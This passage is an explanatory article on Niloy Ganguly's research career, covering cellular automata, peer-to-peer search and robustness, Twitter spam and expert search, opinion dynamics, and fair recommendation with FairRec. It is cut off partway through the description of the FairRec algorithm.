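# Niloy Ganguly: career and research in complex networks, social computing and fair recommendation

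## Education, Dresden and early work on networks, 1992–2012

Niloy Ganguly is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur, in West Bengal. He founded the Complex Networks Research Group (CNeRG) there and has headed the institute's computer science department since April 2025. He first studied cellular automata (grids of simple computing cells), then file-sharing networks, and has since worked on social media, fair recommendation and language models.

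Much of this work treats its subject as a network, a set of nodes joined by links. A node can be a computer, a person or a railway station, and a link can be a data connection, a friendship or a stretch of track. A node's degree is the number of links it has, and a network's degree distribution is the share of nodes with each degree. If 900 of 1,000 computers have two links each and the other 100 have twenty, the degree distribution is 90% at degree 2 and 10% at degree 20. The mean degree is 3.8, although no computer has three or four links.

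A complex network is a large network whose pattern of links is neither regular nor purely random. Physicists developed much of the early theory, and Ganguly was among the earlier computer scientists to take it up and build services on it, according to IIT Kharagpur's *Short Bio of Niloy Ganguly*.

### Education and first posts

Ganguly's published CV lists a BTech in computer science from IIT Kharagpur in 1992, a master's degree from Jadavpur University in Kolkata in 1995, and a doctorate in May 2004 from the engineering institute at Shibpur, now the Indian Institute of Engineering Science and Technology (IIEST). He worked as a system programmer at a Kolkata company in 1993 and as a systems analyst at the city's Regional Computer Center in 1995 and 1996. He then lectured in Haldia, in Durgapur and, from February 1999, at a management institute in Kolkata.

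His doctoral adviser was Parimal Pal Chaudhuri. IIT Kharagpur's *Publications* page lists his thesis, *Cellular Automata Evolution*, under B.E. College (Deemed University), the Shibpur institute's name at the time. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Niloy Ganguly* entry also names Chaudhuri but wrongly places the doctorate at the Indian Institute of Science, in 2003.

### Classifying patterns with cellular automata

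A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each holding a value, usually 0 or 1. All the cells update together at each time step, with no central control, and each cell's new value depends on its own old value and those of its neighbours. Because a finite set of cells can form only a finite number of patterns, a finite automaton with fixed rules must eventually settle into an unchanging pattern or a repeating loop of patterns.

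For example, suppose five cells form a ring, and at each step every cell adopts the majority value among itself and its two neighbours. The pattern 11010 becomes 11101, then 11111, and stays there. The pattern 11011, which differs from 11010 in one place, also ends at 11111, while 00100 ends at 00000.

This is enough for a crude classifier. The designer looks for rules under which all the examples of one class reach the same stable state, or the same few, and the examples of another class reach different ones. To classify a new pattern, one loads it into the cells and runs the automaton until it reaches a stable state, which indicates the class. A slightly damaged pattern will often reach the same state as the intact one, so the method is useful for recognition as well as for sorting.

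Ganguly's thesis applied this idea to pattern classification and recognition. The same group at Shibpur also applied cellular automata to hashing, message authentication and encryption, according to the titles that IIT Kharagpur lists from 2000 onwards. In a 2005 journal article with Biplab Sikdar and Pal Chaudhuri, Ganguly used an automaton-based classifier to diagnose faults in integrated circuits.

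### Dresden and the immune-inspired search

Ganguly moved to Germany before receiving his doctorate. From July 2003 to May 2005 he was a research scientist at the Technical University of Dresden, where he worked with Andreas Deutsch on BISON, a European Commission project on biology-inspired techniques for self-organisation in changing networks. In 2004 he and Deutsch published a cellular automaton model of a search algorithm for peer-to-peer networks. The model was directly linked to his thesis, which also dealt with systems in which every unit follows local rules.

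In a peer-to-peer network, users' computers (the peers) exchange files directly. Systems such as Gnutella have no central directory of which peer holds which file, so a search query has to pass from peer to peer. The simplest method is flooding, in which every peer forwards the query to all its neighbours. Ganguly and Deutsch, in *Developing Efficient Search Algorithms for P2P Networks Using Proliferation and Mutation*, objected that flooding produces enormous traffic and slows the whole system down. The lower-traffic alternative was to send out a fixed number of query packets, each of which moved from peer to peer at random.

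The Dresden group based a third approach on the immune system. When B cells, a type of white blood cell, meet a foreign body, they multiply and mutate, producing antibodies that track it down. In *Design Of An Efficient Search Algorithm For P2P Networks* (2004), Ganguly, Deutsch and Canright presented ImmuneSearch, an algorithm in which query packets play the part of the antibodies.

Each peer has one profile for what it holds and another for what it tends to look for. Both are strings of ten binary digits, and so is the query. The similarity of two strings is ten minus the number of places in which they differ. When a query reaches a peer, the peer runs through three steps:

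1. It compares the query with what it holds. If the similarity passes a set threshold, it reports a hit.
2. If the query is close enough to either of its profiles, the peer changes its neighbours so as to move nearer to the peer that sent the query. How far it moves depends on the distance between the two and on how well they match.
3. If the query is close enough to what it holds, the peer sends several copies into its neighbourhood and mutates some of them. Otherwise it passes the single packet to one neighbour.

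The search therefore makes copies where it has just found a good match. Over many searches, the moves in the second step also bring peers with similar content together, so the copies reach peers that are likely to have the file.

Ganguly and his co-authors simulated 10,000 peers on a 100-by-100 grid whose opposite edges join. They drew the peers' profiles from a skewed distribution, in which a few kinds of content are very common and most are rare. Each search ran for 50 time steps and was scored by the number of matching items it found. They averaged the results over rounds of 100 searches, ran 100 rounds, and repeated the whole experiment 20 times. Every method got the same number of packets, so none could find more items simply by sending more messages.

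Limited flooding found the fewest items, and random walks did somewhat better. Two versions of the packet-multiplying scheme with fixed neighbours came next, and the one that multiplied packets more freely did worse. ImmuneSearch found the most items, and it improved over roughly the first 25 rounds, while clusters of similar peers formed.

Because peers in real networks come and go, Ganguly and colleagues also tested replacing between 0.5% and 50% of peers in every round. ImmuneSearch continued to outperform simple multiplication until the replacement rate reached 50%. Replacing 0.5% of peers mostly gave better results than replacing none, so they concluded that a little turnover helps.

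Comparing ImmuneSearch with random walks at equal packet numbers is not entirely fair, because ImmuneSearch also rearranges connections and a packet count omits that work. But the versions that only multiply packets also beat random walks, so part of the gain does not come from rearrangement. In *Design and Analysis of a Bio-inspired Search Algorithm*, Ganguly, Brusch and Deutsch (2005) found the same advantage over several variants of the random walk and traced it to how fast multiplying packets spread.

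The grid is a more serious limitation because every peer on it has the same number of neighbours, unlike peers in file-sharing networks. Ganguly and colleagues named trials in more realistic conditions as the next step.

### How superpeer networks break

Ganguly returned to IIT Kharagpur as an assistant professor in June 2005. His research shifted from how to search a peer-to-peer network to whether the network would stay connected. He worked on this with Bivas Mitra, who became his third doctoral graduate, with Sujoy Ghose of the same department, and with the physicist Fernando Peruani, then in Dresden.

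They concentrated on superpeer networks, such as the file-sharing service KaZaA, in which a few well-connected machines serve many weakly connected ones. These networks are vulnerable to churn, which is when ordinary users switch off their machines without warning, and to attackers who pick out the superpeers and overwhelm them with requests.

Either way the network loses nodes, and what matters is whether the survivors still form one giant component, a connected piece that takes in a sizeable share of the whole network. Mitra, Afaque and colleagues, in *Developing Analytical Framework to Measure Robustness of Peer-to-Peer Networks*, derived a general condition for this in 2006. Let p_k be the share of nodes with degree k, and let q_k be the share of those nodes that survive. The giant component is on the point of falling apart when

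Σ k(k − 1) p_k q_k = ⟨k⟩

where the sum runs over all degrees and ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree before any damage.

The original derivation uses generating functions, which are power series that encode probability distributions, but a simpler argument gives the same result. A link chosen at random is ten times as likely to lead to a given node with twenty links as to a given node with two, so the chance of arriving at a node of degree k is k p_k / ⟨k⟩. That node has survived with probability q_k, and if it has, it offers k − 1 other links to follow. The average number of onward links is therefore the sum above divided by ⟨k⟩. If this average is greater than one, each step reaches more of the network than the last and the connected piece keeps growing. If it is less than one, the growth soon stops.

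In the network from the start of this section, where 90% of nodes have degree 2 and 10% have degree 20, the effect of removing nodes depends heavily on which ones are removed. The mean degree is 3.8. The ordinary peers contribute 2 × 1 × 0.9 = 1.8 to the sum and the superpeers contribute 20 × 19 × 0.1 = 38, for a total of 39.8.

- **Random failure.** Every node survives with the same probability q, so the network breaks when 39.8q = 3.8. That gives q = 0.095. About 90.5% of all nodes have to fail.
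- **Attack on the superpeers.** All the ordinary peers survive and only the superpeers' share q falls, so the network breaks when 1.8 + 38q = 3.8. That gives q = 0.053. The attacker has to remove about 95% of the superpeers, which is only 9.5% of all nodes.

Peers of degree 2 cannot hold the network together by themselves, because their contribution of 1.8 is less than the required 3.8, the mean degree. If each peer has five links instead, the mean degree rises to 6.5 but the peers' contribution rises to 18, so the network survives the loss of every superpeer. To break it up, the attacker must also remove about 64% of the ordinary peers, for a total of about 67% of all nodes.

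Mitra, Peruani and colleagues (2007), in *Analyzing the Vulnerability of Superpeer Networks Against Attack*, found the same turn in networks with a mean degree of 10 and superpeers of degree 50. With peers of degree 1, their formula gives a breaking point of about 18% of nodes. At degree 3, the figure drops to about 15% because the mean degree stays fixed, so better-connected peers leave room for fewer superpeers. The attacker then has fewer targets, and the peers still have too few links to hold the network together on their own. At degree 5 they have enough, and the breaking point rises to 50%.

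The same paper also covers less well-informed attackers, who remove a node of degree k with probability proportional to k^γ. At γ = 0 the attack is random failure, and as γ increases, more of the damage falls on the superpeers. In a network with a mean degree of 5, where peers have degree 3 and superpeers have degree 25, random failure would have to remove about 92% of the nodes to break the network apart. At γ = 1.171, removing 17% of the nodes is enough, because the attack removes every superpeer along with about 8% of the peers.

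Mitra, Peruani and colleagues (2007) calculated in *Brief Announcement* that networks with a mean degree of 5 and superpeers of degree 30 or 50 survive churn that randomly removes more than 70% of their nodes, for every share of superpeers they studied. The share of nodes a network can lose falls sharply once superpeers make up less than 5% of it.

The authors checked their attack formulas on simulated networks of 5,000 nodes, repeating each experiment 500 times, and reported almost perfect agreement. But they wired those networks at random, subject only to the chosen degrees, which is also what the mathematics assumes. The agreement therefore confirms the derivation but does not show that the numbers hold for a real network such as KaZaA.

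The derivation assumes that the network is infinitely large, that a node's degree is uncorrelated with the degrees of its neighbours, and that no peer looks for new neighbours during the attack. "Falling apart" here means that the giant component is gone, and users would presumably notice failing searches long before that.

Network size turned out to be the smaller problem. In *Generalized theory for node disruption in finite size complex networks*, Mitra, Ganguly and colleagues (2008) used a different method, calculating how an attack changes the degree distribution of the surviving nodes. For very large networks, the method gave the same condition as before. For a network of N nodes under random failure, they found a correction proportional to 1/N, which in the example above would lower the breaking point from 90.5% to about 90.0% even if the network had only 50 nodes. Their simulations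 gave an exponent of −0.92, with an error of 0.05, compared with the theoretical value of −1. They attributed the difference to correlations that the theory ignores.

Correlation is the harder problem because superpeer networks have it by design, with ordinary peers attaching to superpeers and superpeers to one another. The 2008 paper restricts its results to uncorrelated networks. Srivastava, Mitra and colleagues extended the theory in *Attacks on Correlated Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2011), arguing that real networks are not randomly wired because peers choose their connections according to need. In a talk on the subject, *Stability Analysis of Real-World P2P Networks*, Ganguly reported preliminary results in which the correlation between neighbours' degrees largely influenced the stability of real peer-to-peer networks. The 90.5% and 9.5% in the worked example are best read as a measure of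 the contrast between accident and attack, not as a forecast for any actual service.

### Consonants and railways

Alongside the engineering work, Ganguly applied networks to language with his doctoral student Animesh Mukherjee and with Monojit Choudhury. They studied consonant inventories, the sets of consonants that languages use, as a network with two layers, one of languages and one of consonants. Links run only between the layers, joining each language to the consonants in its inventory. The degree of a language is the size of its inventory, and the degree of a consonant is the number of languages that use it. One can also drop the languages and link any two consonants that occur in the same language, which gives a network of the sounds that tend to go together.

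IIT Kharagpur's list of publications on this subject begins in 2006. A 2007 paper presents a "redundancy ratio" as an invariant property of consonant inventories across the world's languages. That year Peruani, Choudhury, Mukherjee and Ganguly also published a numerical and analytical study of how two-layer networks develop a degree distribution that does not follow a power law, in which a few nodes have very many links and most have few. By 2010 the group was treating consonants as one case of a wider class of systems, in which a set of basic units combines into many larger ones.

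*Some insights on Recent Spate of Accidents in Indian Railways*, by Saptarshi Ghosh, Avishek Banerjee and Ganguly, appeared in the physics journal *Physica A* in 2012. It followed a statistical analysis of the Indian railway network that Ghosh, Ganguly and others had published the year before. According to IIT Kharagpur, the study combined the railways' physical infrastructure and traffic patterns with a model of delays, and identified the country's most accident-prone zones and systemic shortcomings in the infrastructure. Several Indian newspapers reported on it, and the *Deccan Herald* cited heavy traffic and poor infrastructure on the Indo-Gangetic plain, the densely populated belt across northern India, in its headline. By then, Ghosh and Ganguly were also studying the much larger network of Twitter users.

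## Social media research with the Max Planck Institute, 2010–2019

Ganguly's main partner in Twitter research was Krishna Gummadi's group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Germany. The Kharagpur group had begun this research on its own. *Spammers' Networks within Online Social Networks* (2011), by Ghosh, Korlam and Ganguly, described how spam accounts linked up in "spam farms" and followed large numbers of legitimate users.

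The first joint papers followed in 2012. They used a complete snapshot of Twitter from August 2009, with about 55 million accounts, 1.96 billion follower links and 1.76 billion tweets. The snapshot came from an earlier study that Gummadi co-wrote with Fabricio Benevenuto, a Brazilian computer scientist who also worked on both 2012 papers discussed below.

Both papers acknowledge a grant from the Indo-German Max Planck Centre for Computer Science (IMPECS). Ganguly's CV also lists a 6-million-rupee joint project with MPI-SWS on online social networks, which ran from 2012 to 2017. IIT Kharagpur's *Projects Involved* lists India's Department of Science and Technology and IMPECS as the project's funders. In 2018 and 2019, the Data Transparency Lab paid a further $50,000 for joint work on demographic bias in social media.

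In October 2012 Ganguly and Gummadi held a two-day workshop at Kharagpur on social computing, the study and design of systems in which people interact through computers. IIT Kharagpur's *Workshop Program Schedule* (2012) lists an open discussion, led by Ganguly, on creating a society for the field in India.

Several younger researchers moved between the two groups. Saptarshi Ghosh finished his doctorate under Ganguly in 2013 and went to MPI-SWS on a Humboldt fellowship the next year. According to IIEST Shibpur, he won a Max Planck grant in 2015 for four years of research visits. Parantapa Bhattacharya, another of Ganguly's doctoral students, listed both institutions as his affiliation. Muhammad Bilal Zafar was a doctoral student in Gummadi's group. According to MPI-SWS, Abhijnan Chakraborty also joined that group, for postdoctoral work after his doctorate with Ganguly.

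### Link farming

On Twitter, one user can follow another without being followed back. Search engines ranked tweets partly by how well connected their authors were, so spammers gained from having followers even if none of them read the spam. Link farming is the exchange of links between unrelated users to gain this kind of influence. In *Understanding and Combating Link Farming in the Twitter Social Network*, Ghosh, Viswanath and colleagues (2012) investigated who linked to spammers.

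In February 2011, they revisited every account in the snapshot to identify spammers and found that Twitter had suspended 379,340 accounts. Because Twitter could also suspend accounts for inactivity, the team checked the shortened web links that these accounts had posted and kept the 41,352 accounts with at least one link that the shortening services had blacklisted.

These accounts made up less than 0.08% of Twitter, but they followed more than 15 million users, or 27% of the network. About 1.38 million users followed at least one of them. The spammers also followed 82% of these users, and that 82% supplied 91% of the spammers' incoming links.

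Just 100,000 users accounted for 60% of the links, and on average they followed back 80% of the spammers that followed them. Of these users, 71% had more than 1,000 followers, compared with less than 0.3% of a random sample. They included Barack Obama's campaign account, Britney Spears and the airline JetBlue, along with many bloggers and marketers. The authors had expected the links to come from fake accounts and from ordinary users with few followers who followed back out of politeness.

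Some of the 100,000 could have been spammers themselves, and Twitter had suspended nearly 19% of them by July 2011. But more than 76% were still active, and when three volunteers each examined 100 of these active accounts, all three judged 86 to be real. Ghosh and colleagues called these users "social capitalists" because they seemed to follow back almost anyone to build an audience. The researchers conjectured this motive from the users' profiles and links, without asking the users themselves.

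A mutual link in a snapshot also does not show who followed first. To test whether users follow back, the team opened a new account with two tweets and no profile details, then followed 500 of the 100,000 users. Within three days 65 of them (13%) had followed back, which put the account in the top 9% of Twitter by PageRank. PageRank, which Google devised for web pages, gives a user a high score if high-scoring users follow them. The 13% is well below the 80% in the snapshot, but the experiment was short and took place long after the snapshot.

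The proposed remedy, Collusionrank, works like PageRank in reverse. It gives known spammers a negative score and passes part of it to the people who follow them. The score c(n) of user n is

c(n) = α Σ c(m) / F(m) + (1 − α) d(n)

where the sum runs over every user m whom n follows, and F(m) is the number of followers m has. The starting penalty d(n) is −1 divided by the number of known spammers if n is one of them, and 0 otherwise. The constant α, set at 0.85, determines how much of the score comes from the accounts a user follows.

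For example, if the only known spammer follows nobody and has ten followers, the spammer's score is 0.15 × (−1) = −0.15. Each follower then receives 0.85 × (−0.15) / 10, or about −0.013. If one of them has five followers, each of those receives about −0.002. One such link lowers a user's score only slightly, but the penalties add up for a user who follows many spammers. They also reach spammers whom Twitter has not yet caught, because those spammers follow social capitalists, who follow known spammers.

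Ghosh and colleagues added this score to PageRank and tested the combined ranking with only 600 of the 41,352 spammers marked as known. PageRank alone put more than 40% of the spammers in the top fifth of all users. The combined ranking put 94% of them in the bottom tenth, along with 98% of the social capitalists.

The method heavily penalizes legitimate users. Of the 100,000 users with the highest PageRank, about 20,000 fell to very low positions, and about 17,500 of those were social capitalists. The authors intended the penalty to make popular users more careful about whom they follow. But they tested the ranking on a fixed snapshot, which cannot show whether users would change their habits. Spammers could also adapt, for instance by no longer following the accounts that pass on the penalty.

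### Finding experts through Lists

Link farming made follower counts a poor guide to whom to trust. The group's second system of 2012 was *Cognos*, a search engine for experts that used Twitter's Lists instead (Ghosh, Sharma and colleagues, 2012). A List is a named group of accounts whose tweets a user wants to read together, such as "Tennis players" or "Politics". Users usually create Lists for convenience, but the names also describe the people on them, and *Cognos* used these descriptions to find experts.

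Cognos first splits run-together names such as "TennisPlayers" into words, reduces them to their stems and removes uninformative ones such as "Twitter". It keeps nouns and adjectives, and groups similar spellings from different languages, such as "politics" and "politica". This leaves a set of topics for each account, with a count of how often each occurs in the Lists that include the account. For a search, Cognos scores how well those topics match the query and multiplies the result by the logarithm of the number of Lists the account is on. The logarithm keeps very popular accounts from dominating every search.

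The database covered the 1.3 million accounts in the 2009 snapshot that appeared on at least ten Lists, and drew on about 88 million Lists. Cognos correctly linked the information retrieval researcher Mark Sanderson to search and machine learning, although he had 320 followers and was on only 12 Lists.

The authors invited a few hundred people at each of their three home institutions to try the system. These volunteers made 2,136 judgments of individual results for 55 sample queries, and rated the result relevant in 78.7% of them. Some of the negative judgments came from gaps in the volunteers' knowledge. For "cloud computing", volunteers rejected Werner Vogels, one of the main architects of Amazon's cloud services, in six of ten judgments.

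Other volunteers typed in their own queries and compared the top ten results from Cognos with those from Twitter's "Who To Follow" service, without knowing which was which. The analysis covered the 27 queries that came up at least twice. Cognos won 12, Twitter won 11 and four were ties. A one-query margin in such a small sample is too small to show which system was better, but Cognos, using Lists alone, roughly matched a commercial service that also used profiles and social links.

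Twitter's service relied partly on what people wrote about themselves. It suggested the comedian Jimmy Fallon as an expert to users searching for "astrophysicist" because he had jokingly called himself one. Cognos did badly on the names of people and organisations, which seldom appear in List titles. It was also open to manipulation because anyone could create fake Lists, although the authors had seen little evidence of this.

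Keeping Cognos current was harder than building it. Twitter was gaining about 740,000 users a day, and checking each one took at least two requests, or 1.48 million requests a day. Twitter had given three of the team's machines special permission to make 20,000 requests an hour each, or 1.44 million a day in total. The team therefore checked only Lists made by the million users who were best at following popular accounts. This took three weeks and found an estimated 70.6% of all accounts that appeared on 1,000 or more Lists.

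The same experts could also be used to filter tweets. In a 2015 journal article, Zafar, Bhattacharya, Ganguly, Gummadi and Ghosh compared a random sample of the Twitter stream with a sample of tweets from experts only. A random sample suits studies of what Twitter users post, because it includes chatter and spam in their actual proportions. An expert sample is a poor basis for measuring public opinion because it leaves out most users, but it may be a better source of reliable news.

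Zafar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2016) studied how to find important news on Twitter in *On the Wisdom of Experts vs. Crowds*. Existing large-scale systems searched all tweets for keywords and used crowd endorsements to decide which were important, but spammers can imitate both. Chakraborty and Ganguly (2019) later reported in an overview, *Online Social Networks to Foster Long-Term Welfare*, that the List-based methods identified experts far more accurately than methods that analyse users' posts.

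### Forecasting opinions with SLANT

Ganguly also worked with a second MPI-SWS researcher, Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez, on how opinions spread. De, Valera and colleagues (2015) introduced a model called SLANT in *Learning and Forecasting Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* and presented it at the machine learning conference NIPS in 2016. Abir De was Ganguly's doctoral student, Isabel Valera worked with Gomez-Rodriguez, and the remaining author was Sourangshu Bhattacharya of IIT Kharagpur.

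Earlier models mostly treated a post as if it were the opinion itself and updated everyone's opinions together in rounds. In SLANT each user has a hidden opinion that can change at any moment, and other people see it only when the user posts. The hidden opinion of user u at time t is

x_u(t) = α_u + Σ_v a_vu Σ_i m_i e^(−ω(t − t_i))

- α_u is the opinion that u starts with.
- The first sum runs over every user v whom u follows, and a_vu is the strength of v's influence on u.
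- The second sum runs over every message i that v posted before time t. The message's sentiment is m_i, negative or positive, and t_i is the time of posting.
- ω is the rate at which the influence of a message fades, and e is the base of natural logarithms.

When user u posts, the post's sentiment is drawn at random from a bell curve centred on x_u(t), the user's hidden opinion at time t. The post is therefore a noisy measurement of that opinion.

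Suppose a user starts with an opinion of 0.2 and follows one friend, whose influence is 0.5 and halves every two hours. The friend posts a message with sentiment 0.8. The user's opinion rises to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, then falls to 0.4 after two hours and 0.3 after four. If the user posts after two hours, the post will have a sentiment of around 0.4.

Opinions change only when somebody posts, so the model must also specify when people post. In the simpler version, each user posts at a constant average rate. The other version uses a Hawkes process, in which each message temporarily raises the chance of more messages from its sender and the sender's followers.

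With constant rates, De and colleagues could calculate where average opinions would settle. For example, two users might follow only each other and both start with an opinion of 0.2. Each posts once an hour, with influence 0.5 and a fading rate of 1 per hour. Their average opinion x must satisfy x = 0.2 + 0.5x, so their influence on each other doubles it from 0.2 to 0.4. If the influence were 1 or more, their opinions would grow without limit.

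The researchers tested SLANT on five sets of tweets about events in politics, film and sport. A standard program scored each tweet's sentiment between −1 and 1. They fitted the model to the first 90% of the messages and forecast the sentiment of the rest up to several hours ahead. SLANT had a lower mean squared error than six competing methods, often by a factor of about ten, and better predicted whether a post would be positive or negative. Its accuracy declined gradually as it forecast further ahead. The Hawkes version did better than the constant-rate one.

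The results are less impressive than they sound, partly because nearly everyone in some of the datasets posted on the same side, which made it easy to predict whether a post would be positive or negative. The test also compared SLANT's forecasts with the sentiment a program assigned to posts, since nobody observed people's hidden opinions. The results therefore support SLANT as a way to predict the sentiment of posts, but they don't show whether its x_u(t) matches what people actually thought.

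The influence values a_vu require even more caution. If u's posts tend to turn positive after v's do, the fitted a_vu will be high. But u may have followed v because they already agreed, or both may have reacted to the same event, such as a goal or an election result. Observational data cannot separate these explanations from real influence, and neither can an accurate forecast, since the model could forecast well under any of them. The model also treats every message from a followed account as read.

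The difference between influence and shared tastes matters to anyone trying to change users' opinions. IIT Kharagpur describes related work by Ganguly on how far users with an incentive could steer others' opinions towards a chosen state. If two users merely share tastes, paying one to post would not change the other's opinion. Distinguishing influence from shared tastes would take an experiment, such as randomly varying which posts people see.

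### Clickbait and disaster tweets

Chakraborty and Ganguly also worked on clickbait, headlines that withhold just enough information to make readers click. In 2016, they and two co-authors built what Chakraborty and Ganguly describe as the first automated clickbait classifier. User surveys then showed that people differed widely in which clickbait they wanted to block, depending on their interests, so the group trained a personal classifier for each reader on the headlines that reader had blocked or clicked. A browser extension used these methods to warn readers about clickbait and offer to hide similar headlines. Chakraborty and Ganguly report that thousands of people worldwide used this extension and similar ones by other researchers.

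Ganguly and Ghosh worked with another doctoral student, Koustav Rudra, on summarising tweets during disasters, when reports of damage are hard to find among prayers and opinions. Their method chose tweets that together covered as many informative words as possible, chiefly nouns, verbs, numbers and place names. It also tracked the objects of verbs such as "kill" and "injure" to keep casualty figures up to date. Relief organisations told the group that they often preferred separate summaries for topics such as missing people or damaged infrastructure. In 2018 Rudra, Ganguly and others added a way to detect smaller events within a disaster from pairs of nouns and verbs, such as "airport shut".

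### Access to Twitter data since 2023

All these systems depended on a public network whose data researchers could collect in bulk. In 2019, Chakraborty and Ganguly wrote that pictures and video were displacing text, and that encrypted services such as WhatsApp were replacing platforms that outsiders could study. According to the notice on MPI-SWS's *Whom to Follow*, Cognos no longer works because Twitter, now called X, has made major changes since 2023 to the interface through which programs request its data, including restrictions on free collection. The link-farming figures describe Twitter in 2009, and a team updating them could no longer count on the free access that Ghosh and colleagues had.

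## Fairness in trending topics and recommendations, 2017–2025

In 2017, Ganguly and his collaborators in Gummadi's group at MPI-SWS began studying how the lists that platforms show their users affect who gains or loses attention. Abhijnan Chakraborty worked on nearly all of this research. The first studies still used Twitter.

### Who makes a topic trend

A topic trends on Twitter when its use suddenly jumps, and Twitter then shows it to a much larger audience. The people who posted about it beforehand therefore influence what other users see. In *Who Makes Trends?* (2017), Chakraborty, Messias and colleagues called these people the trend's promoters and compared them with Twitter's US users as a whole.

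From July to September 2016 the team collected a 1% sample of tweets and checked every five minutes which topics were trending in the US. Few users state their age or race, so the researchers ran profile pictures through Face++, a face recognition service that estimates gender, race and age. They dropped pictures with no face or several faces, which left about 1.7 million of 4 million US users. Three volunteers labelled 100 of the pictures. The Face++ estimates matched the majority label in 88% of cases for gender, 79% for race and 68% for age group. The service had no category for Hispanic users.

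The analysis covered 1,430 trending hashtags with at least 100 promoters of known demographics. For 61% of these hashtags, the promoters' gender balance differed significantly from that of Twitter's users. The figure was 80% for race, and 88% for gender, race and age combined.

The authors counted a group as under-represented if its share of a trend's promoters was less than 80% of its share of users, a threshold US regulators apply to hiring. Women made up 53.1% of users, so they were under-represented in any trend where they made up less than 42.5% of promoters. Women were under-represented more often than men. Black and Asian users, adolescents and middle-aged people were also often under-represented, and middle-aged black women were under-represented most often.

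That last result may partly reflect chance. Black women made up about 7% of users and middle-aged people about 9%, so middle-aged black women were probably less than 1%. A random group of 100 promoters would often include none of them, and under the 80% rule each such group would count as under-representing them. Chance cannot explain the result for women in the same way, because they were more than half of all users.

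People who took up a topic after it began trending were demographically closer to Twitter's users as a whole than its promoters had been. Promoters' demographics also differed between hashtags about the same event. After the shooting of police officers in Dallas in July 2016, 57% of the promoters of #BlackLivesMatter were black, while 74% of the promoters of #PoliceLivesMatter were white. The team launched a public online service that showed the demographics behind any US trend.

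### Trends as an election

In *Equality of Voice*, Chakraborty, Patro and colleagues (2018) treated each 15-minute interval on Twitter as an election in which users voted for hashtags by posting them, and the winning hashtags made up the trending list.

In their US data from 2017, hashtags needed few votes to trend. On average, only 0.052% of the 15 million users took part in each interval, many of them voted more than once, and their votes were split among 3,000 or more hashtags. Most trends had the support of less than 0.001% of users, or about 150 people. The data included only 1% of tweets, so real participation must have been higher, but such a system still favours small groups that post often.

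Ganguly and his co-authors proposed using the single transferable vote, in which every voter ranks all the candidates. A candidate that reaches a quota wins. The quota is the number of voters divided by one more than the number of places, rounded down, plus one. Votes above the quota pass to those voters' next choices. If no candidate reaches the quota, the one with the fewest votes is eliminated and its votes also pass to those voters' next choices.

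In the authors' example, 100 users choose two of five items, whose first-choice votes are 30, 9, 20, 19 and 22. Items 1 and 2 are similar, as are items 3 and 4. Item 5 is an extreme opinion that 78 users rank last. If only first choices count, items 1 and 5 win. With transfers, the quota is 34:

1. Item 2 drops out, and its 9 votes take item 1 to 39. Item 1 wins.
2. Item 1's 5 surplus votes go to item 4, which now has 24.
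3. Item 3 is the weakest with 20 and drops out. Its votes take item 4 to 44, and item 4 wins.

Users could not be expected to rank a thousand hashtags every 15 minutes, so the team inferred their rankings. They used the expert data behind Cognos to compare the topics of the experts each user followed with the topics of the experts posting each hashtag. This gave a vote even to users who had posted nothing. When ten volunteers ranked hashtags themselves, the inferred rankings had an average correlation of 0.70 with theirs, where 1 is a perfect match.

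The test covered July 2017 and treated a random sample of 300,000 users as voters. The researchers called a user satisfied if at least one of that user's ten favourite hashtags made the list. The transferable vote satisfied more than 70% of users, while Twitter's own trends satisfied fewer than half. Counting every post as a vote selected hashtags that, on average, 25% of users ranked in their bottom tenth, but the transferable vote selected almost none that anyone ranked so low. Results were similar for the most-read stories on the Norwegian news site Adresseavisen.

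These scores are biased in the method's favor, because the same inferred rankings served as its ballots and as the measure of satisfaction. Counting everyone's inferred first choice, without any transfers, also satisfied more than 70%, so most of the gain came from including silent users. The demographic result is stronger evidence. The method used no information about gender, race or age, yet the people posting its chosen hashtags were demographically closer to Twitter's overall population than the people posting the hashtags chosen by any other method.

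### The problem with showing everyone their favourites

Unlike a trending list, which is the same for everyone, most recommendations are personal. On a two-sided platform, which matches customers with producers, recommendations also affect which producers earn a living. The usual method predicts how much customer u would like item p, expressed as a relevance score V_u(p), then shows each customer the k items with the highest scores.

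Patro, Biswas and colleagues (2020), in *FairRec*, simulated such top-k lists with k = 20. Ganguly wrote the paper with Gummadi, Chakraborty, Gourab Patro of IIT Kharagpur and Arpita Biswas of the Indian Institute of Science. They used two sources of data:

- **Google Local:** 11,172 customers and 855 businesses in and around Manhattan. One set of scores divided a business's average rating by its distance from the customer, and another came from a model that predicts ratings from past ones.
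- **Last.fm:** 1,892 listeners and 17,632 artists, with scores predicted from play counts.

If all producers appeared equally often, the least-shown half would fill 50% of the places on customers' lists. In the simulation, that half filled 32% with the distance-based Google scores, 5% with the predicted Google ratings and 11% on Last.fm.

The paper measures the two sides separately. A customer's utility is the total relevance of the items shown, divided by the total for that customer's k best items:

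φ_u = Σ V_u(p) over the items shown / Σ V_u(p) over the k best items

A top-k list therefore has a utility of 1. A producer's exposure is the number of lists that contain its item. With m customers, n producers share mk places.

This definition gives the bottom of a list as much weight as the top, although people pay more attention to the top. The authors acknowledged this limit. *FairSort* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a later method for the same problem, weighted position r by 1/log₂(r + 1). With these weights, first place counts as 1 and twentieth as about 0.23, so two restaurants that appear on the same number of lists could differ more than fourfold in the attention they receive.

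Always recommending the least-shown items would make exposure nearly equal, but in the simulation it greatly reduced customers' utility, and some customers lost much more than others. Patro and his co-authors instead proposed giving every producer a minimum exposure, which they compared to a minimum wage, and dividing the resulting loss of utility fairly among customers.

### How FairRec divides the places

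Both aims come from the theory of dividing goods that cannot be split. A party's maximin share (MMS) is the most it could secure if it divided the goods into one bundle per party and received the worst bundle. For n producers sharing mk places, this is mk/n, rounded down. Envy-freeness up to one item (EF1), which applies to the customers, allows one customer to prefer another's list only if removing some single item from that list would end the preference.

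FairRec starts by making as many copies of each item as the producers' maximin share and putting the customers in an arbitrary order. It then works in two phases:

1. **Limited copies.** Customers take turns. Each receives the item with the highest relevance score among those that still have copies and are not already on that customer's list. The phase ends when the copies run out, or when the next customer already has every item that is left.
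2. **Unlimited copies.** Customers with short lists continue in turn, now with no limit on copies, until every list has k items.

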